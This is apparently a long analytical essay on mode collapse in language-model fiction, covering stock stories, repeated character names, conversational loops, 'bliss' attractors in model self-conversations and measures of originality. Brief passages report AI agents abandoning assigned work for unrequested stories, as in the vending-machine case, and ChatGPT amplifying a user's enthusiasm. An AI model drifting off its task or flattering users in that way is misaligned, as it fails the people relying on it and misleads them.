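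But it isn't known whether lighthouse stories had any such advantage. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred reply in each preference pair. If the rejected replies mention lighthouses just as often, training on the pairs wouldn't push the model towards them. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the Think version of Olmo 3 loses most of its variety in the supervised stage, before it is trained on any preference pairs. Someone could generate a thousand stories with the copy released after each stage and see when the lighthouse appears.

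Hamilton and Mimno guess that models fall back on the story because it is safe. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some contain adult material, which Olmo rarely writes. A model that learns to avoid both may fall back on what is left, and a story about an old man looking after a lamp is unlikely to offend anyone. They leave this to future work.

According to IBM, the suspected origin of Elias is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5, 166 of which feature him. Models trained on these conversations may have picked up the pattern, which could then have spread between developers as they used those models to write training data for newer ones.

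The counts from Olmo give this some support. Only 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat contain a core word, a much lower share than in most of the other sources, but there are so many of these stories that they still supply about half of the total. Copying would also explain why models from four developers all write about a lighthouse, but not why Claude hardly ever calls the keeper Elias. A direct test would be to retrain Olmo without the 3,053 stories and ask it for a story again.

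### Whether a more detailed prompt helps

A bare "Write a story" prompt is an extreme case, because most people who want a story say something about it. Hamilton and Mimno mention in a footnote that more complex prompts led to similar behaviour, but they give no figures. Other studies do, and in general more detailed prompts make the texts less alike without removing the models' habits.

In an early study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) prompted three OpenAI models to write stories as different authors, such as an educated Black American woman or a straight man with no education. The prompts also varied the audience and the type of story. Each model wrote one story for each of 1,458 combinations, or 4,374 in all. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly named characters Amara, Rachel and Mary, regardless of the assigned author.

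Hamilton compared the models only with one another, so the study has no human baseline. Its main measure is also hard to interpret. A program that groups texts by shared vocabulary found more distinct topics in gpt-3.5-turbo's stories than in the older models'. Hamilton takes this as a sign of less variety, not more, because the program reports a topic only when many stories share the same words, and the older models' stories mostly had too little in common to form topics. This interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on Hamilton's own reading of the stories and the topics.

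Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, gave the models something to write about. Each prompt contained five pictograms, either as an image or as a list of words, and the story had to use all five in order. Twenty models wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, with 88,919 named characters. The measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from the same set of stories have the same name:

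S = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the number of characters in total. With ordinary prompts, S averaged 7.3%. A model's favourite name typically went to more than a fifth of its characters, which by itself contributes over 4 percentage points.

As a human baseline, Mozo Quesada and colleagues used official registers of real people's names. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories is among the five most common in the registers. In French, Leo tops both lists, but the name accounts for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. The models therefore aren't just picking popular names. A more relevant comparison would be how often novelists reuse a name, which the registers don't measure.

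Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and S rose slightly in 13 of the 20. Banning each model's 20 favourite names cut S to about 1.6%, but the models partly switched to new favourites. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. The names also became stranger, and the share of English characters with a real first name fell from 52% to 20%.

It worked much better to have the model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. This reduced S by 89%. Adding a program that counted the names already used and rejected the common ones brought S down to 0.4%. An ordinary chatbot can't do this by itself because it has no access to the names it used in other people's stories.

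Changing the names doesn't necessarily change the story. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues left out the pictograms, the average similarity in meaning between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and they report that this happened whatever the characters were called. Concrete details therefore add some variety, though the difference is modest. Showing the details as a picture rather than a list also reduced the repetition of names in four of the five model families they tested both ways.

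Poems allow a more systematic test because forms and topics are easy to list. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write a prompt for each combination. Sixteen open models then wrote 1.13 million poems. Although every prompt named a topic, all sixteen models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Other habits are specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. When asked for a haiku about incarceration, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

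Overlap also varied by form, with haiku on the same topic sharing about 16% of their content words on average and couplets about 8%. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models approach human variety when the prompt is especially rare or unusual, but they only report comparisons between forms and between models, not between common and rare topics.

Matthews and Hamilton's human baseline is 1,442 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs account for about 12% of all rhymes in those poems, compared with 31% to 50% for the models. Part of this gap comes from the difference in collection size, since a bigger collection contains more rare rhymes, which makes its top 1% a longer list. They also point out that the poets are published and presumably better than average.

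They call the models lazy rather than incapable, because even the weakest rhymer rhymed 3,794 different words across its poems. This agrees with evidence that post-training often narrows what a model does by default more than what it can do, though the default is what matters to someone who never asked for a story.

### From requested stories to unrequested ones

Every text in these four studies was written on request. To infer that the "hi" stories are also stock stories, we have to assume that a model chooses characters and a setting in much the same way whether the user asks for a story or only sends a greeting, and that the conversation adds too little detail to push the model away from its defaults.

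The first assumption is plausible because the same network writes both kinds of story, but a habit can be tied to one kind of request, as text-davinci-002's favourite random number was. Post-training data contains thousands of requests for stories and presumably very few strings of sixty greetings. A model that has learned to answer "write a story" with a lighthouse story may have learned nothing about how to answer the eighth "hi". The form differs too, since the lighthouse stories average 640 words and arrive in a single reply, while a "hi" serial comes in instalments and has to give the user a reason to send the next greeting.

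As for the second assumption, most of what is memorable in these Mythos Preview stories comes from the conversation, even though one repeated word is hardly more informative than "Write a story". Hi-topia, the Hi Tower and the Ungreeter all take their names from the greeting, and the plots follow the message count.

Even so, a specific starting point doesn't guarantee a fresh story. OpenAI's overtrained model ended up at wedding parties from many kinds of openings, and Elara still appeared in Zhang and colleagues' stories when the first line was prescribed.

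The casts look different. Greg the turtle, Doug the duck and a prime number called Maureen would not fit easily into a story about a man alone with his lamp. The absence of Elias proves little, because Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly uses him either and Mythos Preview may have other characters that it reuses.

The "hi" stories do somewhat resemble the stock stories in theme. The pigeon in the Hi Garden, whose every episode ends with "Still here", keeps a vigil much as a lighthouse keeper does. That theme could have come from the stock stories or from the prompt, since a user who only says "hi" also suggests waiting and solitude. The short story that Anthropic staff requested from Mythos Preview, about a sign painter and his apprentice, is closer to the stock pattern of old-fashioned trades than any of the "hi" stories, though it is only one example.

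The vending-machine stories resemble the lighthouse story even less. Gemini's despondent agent had an inbox and a restocking problem, both taken directly from its task. If that story is a stock one, it belongs with fiction about lonely machines, and it would not show up in these counts of names and professions.

Comparing "hi" stories only with one another can't show whether a model is falling back on a stock story, because they all share the same odd premise. The evidence would be much stronger if the same animals also appeared when the user had been asking about a spreadsheet, or when an agent had run out of things to sell. The wedding parties were convincing because they appeared in unrelated contexts.

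Stock stories also can't explain why a model starts telling a story, though they may help explain which one it tells. A model could collapse into answering nearly every greeting with a serial, even if no two serials were alike. It could also drift into fiction in only one run in fifty but end up in Hi-topia every time it did.

An experiment could separate the conversation's influence from the model's defaults. Researchers would ask one model for a thousand stories without specifying any details, and for a thousand serials written for a visitor who only ever says "hi". They would then collect a thousand unrequested stories that it wrote in response to real strings of greetings, and compare the casts and plots of all three sets. If the unrequested stories resembled the serials but not the stories requested without details, the repeated greetings would explain most of their content. If Doug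 the duck appeared in all three sets, he would be a default character for Mythos Preview, like Elias.

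## How long conversations settle into fixed patterns or loops

Elias turns up in thousands of separate stories, any one of which may read well. People often use "mode collapse" for a single conversation that goes stale after a lively start, too. The conversation may have entered a repetition loop, where it repeats the same words or template without escaping, which one transcript is enough to show. Or it may have reached an attractor, a state that conversations from different starting points tend to reach and then stay in, so identifying one takes many transcripts.

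Loops and attractors can each occur without the other. A model that gets stuck on a line about the sea in one run and on a list of exam questions in the next has loops but no attractor. If two hundred conversations with different openings all end in a varied discussion of how to say goodbye, they have an attractor, even if no sentence occurs twice.

### Why likely text repeats

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) that OpenAI's GPT-2 produced bland text that soon repeated itself when it picked the most likely token at every step. Beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sequence, had the same problem. GPT-2 assigned much lower probability to human writing than to this text, because people keep switching between predictable and surprising words.

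The most likely text can be unlike normal text, as a weather example shows. Suppose each day independently has a 60% chance of sun and a 40% chance of rain. The most likely ten-day sequence is ten sunny days, with a probability of 0.6%, about five times that of any particular sequence of six sunny and four rainy days. But there are 210 such mixed sequences, with a combined probability of 25%. A forecaster who always picks the likelier weather will predict sun every day, even though long runs of sun are rare.

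Drawing tokens at random avoids most of this, but it doesn't help much once a loop has started. When Holtzman and colleagues gave the model a phrase like "I don't know" many times in a row, the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect for whole sentences, and it was usually stronger for sentences that were already likely before any repetition. It is reasonable for a text predictor to learn this pattern, because a line that has already occurred five times probably belongs to a chorus, a form or a log file, where it is likely to occur again.

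Whether a loop ever ends depends on how quickly the chance of leaving it shrinks. If eₖ is the chance that the model leaves after the k-th repetition, the chance that it is still in the loop after n repetitions is

(1 − e₁) · (1 − e₂) · … · (1 − eₙ)

If the chance of a loop ending stays at 20% per repetition, only about 1% of loops last 20 repetitions. If it starts at 20% and halves with each repetition, about 65% of loops never end. Kwon and Zou's results look more like the second case, since loops in their 2026 tests nearly always continued until the text reached the length limit.

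Two models can also keep each other in a loop. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes an experiment in which two models of similar size exchanged messages without system instructions, starting from various seed sentences. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and from then on each model produced much the same text as it received. The 50-token limit on messages often cut off a sentence, which the other model then finished. The models were therefore partly continuing a shared document, and longer messages might give a different result.

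A loop can also have more than one step. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites work by Wang and others (2025) in which a model paraphrased a text, then its own paraphrase, and so on. The results eventually alternated between two versions.

Recent commercial models can still degenerate in long runs. Sherwood News' *Anthropic's Mythos gets tired, hates bad users, and wants to be thanked* reports that the private reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 occasionally turned into emoji-filled gibberish during long tasks. The printed sample, a jumble of playing cards and skulls, looks more like noise than a strict loop.

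### Whether a story can sustain itself

The earlier episodes in a transcript may reinforce a serial in a similar way, since each one is an example of how to answer a "hi". The format repeats, though the words can change completely. The Hi Garden comes closest to a loop, with its rotating times of day and fixed closing words.

But a plot, unlike a phrase, can be used up. Once the crow with a grudge has said hi, the model can't build towards that moment again. Anthropic prints a summary of the golden retriever story in which the Transcendence ceremony takes place at turn 49, and the entries then become quieter and shorter. A model that has built up to a bigger event at each milestone eventually has trouble coming up with the next one.

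Shorter replies could then turn the serial into a real loop, because a short reply is more likely to repeat the previous one exactly. If each token has a 95% chance of matching the token in the same position in the previous reply, a 100-token reply will be an exact copy only 0.6% of the time, but a one-token reply will be a copy 95% of the time. A run of short replies probably also makes another short one more likely. If this is right, the conversation passes through the story and starts to loop only at the end, when the replies are single emojis. That would explain why the "hi" conversations eventually shrink, though nobody seems to have tested it.

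The first part of this account is easy to test on an open model. A researcher could cut a long serial off after one, five and twenty episodes, add another "hi" each time, and measure how likely the model is to begin a new episode. If the probability rises with the number of episodes, as it did for "I don't know", the earlier episodes are making another one more likely. If it is already as high after one episode as after twenty, the greeting is enough to explain the new episode.

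### Conversations between two copies of Claude

Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card has the best figures on the way long conversations end. It reports 200 conversations per model in which the model talked with itself for 30 turns, always starting from some variation on the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

For Claude Opus 4.1, 32% of the conversations ended in what Anthropic calls the spiritual bliss attractor, with long sequences of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. Anthropic found no such endings in models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly ended by exchanging single emojis (66% and 57% of conversations). Mythos Preview usually remained coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of how the conversation could not end.

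The main subject also varied between models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, mostly about its own experience, and half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself. Average emoji use ranged from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

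Anthropic published excerpts from one Mythos Preview conversation that show how the decline can happen. The two instances first discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine or performed. They then write a sonnet together, and one suggests ending it on a turtle, as an image of choosing to stand somewhere without finding bedrock. Later they try to say goodbye. One promises not to answer if another symbol comes, the other agrees to let that be the last word, and the next message is a turtle emoji. The emoji is a good joke about the sonnet, but Anthropic reports that the goodbyes continued after it. A reader would call the conversation creative or stuck depending on whether they saw only the sonnet or only the ending.

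None of the endings that Anthropic describes is a story. These conversations had no task, so this is some evidence that the lack of a task isn't enough to produce a serial. The partner may make the difference. Another instance of the model supplies opinions, questions and lines of verse, but when a user just types "hi", the model has to provide all the material itself.

Mythos Preview's endings also differ between the two experiments. Its "hi" conversations shrank to emojis or a bare "hi", while most of its self-conversations were still in full sentences when they stopped. The simplest explanation is length, because the "hi" conversations went on for far more than 30 turns. With another hundred turns, the goodbyes in the self-conversations might also have shrunk to emojis, as they were starting to do in the printed conversation. If so, Anthropic's 55% figure describes an intermediate stage.

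Another weakness is that all 200 conversations began with nearly the same instruction. A common ending could therefore be the usual response to that instruction, which would be mode collapse across runs. To show an attractor, conversations with very different starting points would have to reach the same ending.

### How common the bliss pattern was

The 32% figure is much lower than those in other accounts. Ko and Geiping write that Claude instances reach the bliss pattern in more than 90% of self-conversations, and the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives a figure of about 100%. Both sources refer to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which has a section on the pattern.

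The figures differ partly because the 32% is for Opus 4.1, a later model. They probably also count different things. The high figures seem to include every conversation that turned to consciousness and gratitude, however it ended, while the 32% includes only those whose final state was bliss.

Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* describes runs that would be counted differently under the two rules. When the models could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically stopped before any spiritual exploration, emojis or meditative silence. Topic figures depend just as much on the rule. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives consciousness as the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, though many of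 the others could still have touched on it.

A lower figure from the 2025 card is better evidence for an attractor. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage about automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. Reaching that state from a harmful task is more surprising than reaching it from an invitation to act freely. The model also clearly left its task in those cases, although its output was closer to a prayer than to a story.

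Anthropic seems to have published no figures on self-conversations since Mythos Preview. The tables of contents in the later cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 list no section on them, as with the "hi" test.

The pattern still appears in research outside Anthropic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message dialogues between two instances of the same model, usually five dialogues per model. Four of the seven models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B) reached what they classify as spiritual bliss in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

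The result for Sonnet 4.5 appears to contradict Anthropic's statement that bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation, but the two teams used different prompts and defined bliss differently. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 itself assign each dialogue to one of six phases, and they counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. A long exchange of single emojis could well count as symbolic compression, whereas Anthropic treats it as a separate ending. The six phases also describe stages on the way to bliss, so a dialogue heading toward a different ending had no category of its own.

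Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt, because models reach it from different starting points. The range of models supports the claim that the state isn't specific to one model. But every dialogue opened with "Hello!" after the same kind of open-ended framing prompt, so the starting points differed mainly in which model was speaking.

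### How a small bias can grow

In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discuss their surprise at seeing the bliss pattern in ordinary experiments. Bowman says that they were only "starting to have some guesses" about the cause.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers an explanation that draws on AI art. When an image generator copies a picture, then copies each copy in turn, the result is often a grotesque caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the argument, each model in a conversation reflects a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the effect compounds.

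A simple formula shows how this could produce an attractor. Let x be the warmth of a message on some scale. Each reply keeps a share a of the warmth of the message before it and adds a small amount b of its own:

xₙ₊₁ = a · xₙ + b

If a is less than 1, the conversation's warmth approaches b / (1 − a), wherever it starts. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, that limit is 1, ten times what one reply adds. A conversation that starts at 0 reaches 0.52 after seven replies and 0.96 after thirty, while one that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.98 after thirty. These numbers are invented, but they show why a bias that nobody would notice in a single reply could dominate a long conversation.

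The same reasoning could apply to storytelling. If each episode of a "hi" serial is a little more dramatic than the last, the story can become an epic without the model planning it.

The experiment's rules explain better than the formula does why Mythos Preview's conversations ended in talk about ending. Neither instance could leave, and each had to answer the other's goodbyes. A person in that position would probably start talking about the problem too. The blog post *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes pairs of Sonnet 4.5 instances that agreed to stop but kept going for dozens of exchanges.

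### Where debates end

Open-ended conversations have no fixed subject, so a model's habits are hard to separate from its choice of topic. Ko and Geiping avoided this problem by giving models something to debate. Two instances debated each of 20 controversial social or political questions for 20 turns, one arguing for and one against. Ko and Geiping then compared how different models' debates ended.

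To do this, they used a program that turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. From each list they subtracted the average for its question, which removes most of the effect of the subject. The final replies from a model's debates then form a cloud of points. Ko and Geiping call the region that the cloud occupies an attractor-like basin, and measure how separate it is from the others with a basin separation score:

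W(A) = the average of ‖sᵢ − m‖² over all i

D(A, B) = the average of ‖sᵢ − tⱼ‖² over all i and j

S(A) = (the smallest D(A, B) for any other model B) / W(A)

Each s is an endpoint of model A, m is the average of A's endpoints, and each t is an endpoint of model B. W measures how spread out A's endpoints are, and D measures how far they are from B's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 1.84 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 2.31.

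Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model's basin is separate from its nearest neighbour. The formula doesn't support this. If g is the distance between the two models' average endpoints, then

D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + g²

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + g²) / W(A)

for whichever model B is nearest. Nothing in the last fraction can be negative, so the score can never fall below 1, whatever the data. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score 2. For example, if both models end at the points 0 and 2 on a line, W is 1 and the four squared distances between their endpoints are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Four of the eight models in the study scored below 2.

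The basins may still be separate, because
two clouds in a 384-dimensional space can have no overlap even when the gap between their centres is smaller than their overall spread. This score alone therefore can't show whether the basins overlap. Ko and Geiping also calculated an F-ratio, a more suitable measure that compares the variation between models with the variation within each one.

Ko and Geiping's other checks are more convincing. Different models' debates start in a shared region and move apart, so the endpoints don't just reflect a style already fully visible in the first reply. When they replaced the opposing roles with two neutral "discussants", the models still ended in separate regions. They also ran some debates three times with different random seeds, and the repeated runs ended in comparable places.

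Ko and Geiping also had another model rate the debates for eight traits. Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model (0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, with Qwen 3.5 next at 0.116). Anthropic found the same habit in half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations. The two teams got this result with different prompts and subjects, as we would expect if the habit is an attractor.

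It is less certain whether the models would stay in these regions. An endpoint in this study is the reply at turn 20, or at turn 10 for Opus 4.5, which Ko and Geiping ran for fewer turns to save money. Most of the "hi" stories were still escalating at their endpoints.

### The missing human

The most serious objection to this evidence is that it comes from two copies of a model talking to each other rather than a person talking to a chatbot. The copies share the same biases, so each tends to strengthen the other's. People get bored, change the subject and end the conversation. In the warmth formula, a partner who returned only half the warmth of each message would lower *a* from 0.9 to 0.5 or less, and the conversation would settle at a warmth of 0.2 or below instead of 1.

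Some convergence may come from how the software presents the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied echoing, in which one model gradually mirrors the other's language and opinions. They compared a standard transcript with one that labels each line as written by the model reading it or by its partner. Echoing almost disappeared with the labelled transcript. Anthropic doesn't describe how its self-conversations labelled the speakers, so it's hard to tell how much labelling affected them.

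One reply to the objection is that the patterns partly survive a change of partner. Ko and Geiping also ran debates between different models, and measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's:

α = (m − s) · (t − s) / ‖t − s‖²

Here s is the model's endpoint when it debates itself, t is the partner's endpoint when it debates itself, and m is where the model ends in the mixed debate. A value of 0 means the model didn't move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved the whole way. Haiku 4.5 moved least (0.266) and GPT-4.1 nano most (0.665). These values are probably somewhat too high, because a repeated debate never ends on exactly the same text, and the formula counts some of that random movement as influence. But the trait ratings also suggest that models move towards their partners. Models that debated Haiku 4.5 started commenting on the conversation much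 more than they did with copies of themselves.

So a different partner changes where a conversation ends without erasing the model's own tendencies. A person would plausibly also move a model away from its usual endpoint, and the model would plausibly influence the person. But even the most different pair in this study were both language models, which reply to every message immediately and never end the conversation.

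The other reply is that human conversations sometimes have the same features as self-conversations. Allan Brooks met each of ChatGPT's enthusiastic replies with more enthusiasm, much as a second copy would have. The user who sends only "hi" doesn't add enthusiasm, but doesn't change the subject or leave either. In the vending-machine simulation, the partner was a program that sent the same instruction hundreds of times. Self-conversations may therefore be a better model of unrequested fiction than of ordinary use, because the known cases come from conversations in which the other side gave the model very little to react to.

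In one self-conversation in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, two instances of Opus 4.6 concluded that a person must have set up the exchange. They ended up repeatedly sending "hi" as a message to that person.

The "hi" test would be worth repeating with an option to end the conversation. When Claude instances had that option, they stopped after about seven turns, and Mythos Preview's "hi" conversations spent about seven turns in confusion before the entertainment began. The match may be a coincidence, but if a model that could leave usually did so at the seventh "hi", that would suggest it produces the serials when it has to keep replying. If it stayed and began a story anyway, its tendency towards fiction would have to be strong enough to appear even when it could stop replying.

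## What would make an unrequested story creative

What caused an unrequested story doesn't determine whether it is creative. A model may start a serial only because it has to keep replying, and the serial may still be good. Many human stories also exist only because an editor had pages to fill.

### Originality and effectiveness

The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger (2012) set out what they called the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness. An original thing is new or unusual, and an effective one is useful, fitting or valuable for some purpose. A thousand random letters are almost certainly original but useless, while "four" is an effective but unoriginal answer to "What is two plus two?" According to *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, most of the field roughly accepts this definition, though researchers still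 disagree considerably about what they are studying.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden also required surprise, and distinguished ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to history. A child who works out alone why 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is a square number has had a creative idea, even though Greek mathematicians had it long before. In her account, a new idea can come from combining familiar ideas, exploring what an existing style allows, or changing the rules of the style. A play in which Hamlet is a crow combines two familiar things. A poet who finds a new subject for a limerick explores a style, and the composers who stopped writing in a key changed the rules of their style.

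By this account, the "hi" stories mostly combine and explore. Hi-topia puts a greeting at the centre of a quest with talking animals, and the Hi Tower explores how far a building can go if it gains a floor with every message. The closest they come to changing a rule is in the conversation itself, where the model treats each message as a signal to continue instead of something to answer. But that rule isn't new, since a parent follows it when they continue a bedtime story each time the child says "and then?"

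### New compared with what

A story can be new to the user who reads it, new among the model's own runs, or new among everything people have written. The same story can be much more original by one of these measures than by another. A story about Elias Thorne, the lighthouse keeper, is fairly unusual in human fiction but among the least original that models write. Hi-topia could be a similar case. Few human authors have probably written about a village named after the word "hi", but Mythos Preview may do it all the time.

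One can express Boden's surprise in bits, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of that kind of story. A story about a village of animals carries 1 bit of surprise if the model answers half of all strings of greetings with one, and about 10 bits if it does so once in a thousand runs. The user sees only one story and cannot know p.

"New to the maker" is even harder to apply to a model, because the maker could be a single run or the trained network. Every story is trivially new to a run, since a run starts with no memory of other runs, but a story that the network writes half the time is hardly new to the network.

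A story can be both creative and the product of mode collapse. A comedian's routine is creative when the comedian writes it, and it may still be very funny on the hundredth night, but the hundredth performance adds no new idea. Similarly, mode collapse means that a thousand transcripts contain one creative idea instead of a thousand. Someone who asks whether a story is creative or a product of mode collapse may therefore be asking about two different things, the story and the model.

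A single long transcript can make a model seem to have more ideas than it does, because models avoid repeating themselves within one. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. When asked for one number, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. When asked for ten in a row, they most often gave ten different numbers, which a truly random process does about once in 650 tries. The base model most often had three repeats, as a random process does. So the post-trained versions varied less than chance between conversations but more than chance within one. A serial that introduces a different animal in each episode could come from the same tendency, so it would be poor evidence that the next user gets different animals.

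### How researchers measure originality

Counting different stories requires a rule for when two stories are the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of replies this way, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to sort ten replies to each prompt into kinds.

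They also combine variety and quality in one score:

U = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of replies, and p is the chance that the user asks for another reply after each one, which they set at 0.8. uᵢ is the quality of reply i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the reply is of a new kind and 0 if it isn't. Ten replies of quality 8 score 8 if all of them differ, but only about 1.8 if all of them are the same. The models date from 2024 or thereabouts, so their scores are mostly of historical interest:

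| Model | Kinds of reply out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The small Llama model was original without being effective. It gave more than twice as many kinds of reply as GPT-4o but scored lower on utility because so many of its replies were poor.

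For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, GPT-4o gave variations on Silvermist and Luna, while the humans' suggestions included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg. Telling a model to aim for unique answers barely helped. But when three leading models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the humans' variety.

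The classifier is the weak point. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues report in the main text that it agreed with human labels on 79% of the test pairs, but in an appendix they give 71%. Even small errors add up because the procedure compares each new reply with every kind found so far. If the classifier wrongly matched one in ten pairs of different replies, ten replies that all differed in kind would count as about seven kinds. The same errors would affect the human answers, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

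Another approach is to break a text into short runs of words and search a large collection of existing text for each one. A joke of twelve words contains eight runs of five words, and if all eight occur together on some website, the joke isn't new to history. Low overlap proves much less, because a model can retell an old joke in new words. Anthropic writes that earlier Opus models mostly recycled puns from the internet, while Mythos Preview's are "seemingly novel". "Seemingly" is a sensible hedge, since a search can't easily show that a pun is new.

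Overlap between a model's own texts is easier to check. In an October 2026 study of model-written poems, Matthews and Hamilton found that Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The models in the study often added unrequested titles, and 195,153 poems had only 32,485 different titles. Eleven models used "The Weight of Light" a total of 1,219 times. These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and the leading commercial ones might do better.

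West and Potts asked people to judge originality directly. The base model of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and two versions trained further wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, the researchers took five poems from each version and held separate contests for the most original poem, the most pleasant one and the preferred one. The base model won all four contests for originality, none for pleasantness and one for preference. Its winning poem about coffee mentions adenosine and neurotransmitters, whereas the other two versions wrote about aroma and the morning.

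If the three versions had been equally original, the base model would have had one chance in 81 of winning all four originality contests. But the study was very small, with only 60 comparisons between 15 poems in each contest. People compared each poem only about eight times, and a single odd poem was enough to win. The word "creativity" in the title also overstates the result, because the contests measured originality. The standard definition of creativity also requires effectiveness, and the base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. If preference is a fair measure of effectiveness, post-training made the poems less original but more effective.

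West and Potts doubt, with good reason, that quick ratings measure artistic merit. Raters' preferences correlated somewhat with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). A strange poem may need a second reading that a paid rater has no reason to give it. Karouzos and colleagues' judges also strongly preferred stories by fully trained models to stories by base models, so the trade-off probably isn't specific to coffee poems, but those judges' preferences may not measure artistic merit either.

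### Good for whom

A user who asks for the total of a spreadsheet column and gets a story about a sign painter has received nothing useful, however good the story is. The same story could succeed with another reader, so its effectiveness depends on both the text and the audience.

Gemini's monologue about the listless agent is funny to read afterwards, but Andon Labs had assigned the agent to run a shop, and hundreds of messages without a sale are a failure at that task.

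A user who sends only a string of greetings has stated no purpose that a story could defeat. In improvised theatre, performers call whatever a partner says an offer, and learn to accept it and add something. A bare "hi" is about the smallest possible offer. A story about a village where every greeting makes news is fairly good improvisation because it builds on the only material the user supplied.

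But the same greetings could come from someone whose app keeps resending a message, or from someone too upset to get any further than hello. That person needs a question more than a story about a tower with aliens. The confused first seven turns of the "hi" conversations may help them most, because those turns at least give them an opening to explain. The people who called these stories creative were Anthropic staff reading transcripts, not the users in the conversations.

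A story can also stop being effective as the conversation continues. A joke that suits the eighth greeting may be tiresome by the eightieth, and a "hi" sent that late may come from a delighted user or from an automated script.

### Invented facts that read like stories

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defended language models' tendency to make things up, even though it seems the opposite of effective fiction when a user needs a fact. They argued that people fill gaps in their knowledge with self-consistent stories, that models do something similar, and that this tendency may be closely tied to a model's ability to write coherent narrative. If they are right, Hi-topia and an imaginary lawsuit could have a common source.

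For their test, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts to tell stories from other text, and used its estimate of the probability that a text is a story as a measure of narrativity. They then compared false and truthful replies in three collections of dialogue. These are the averages:

| Collection | False replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
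| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

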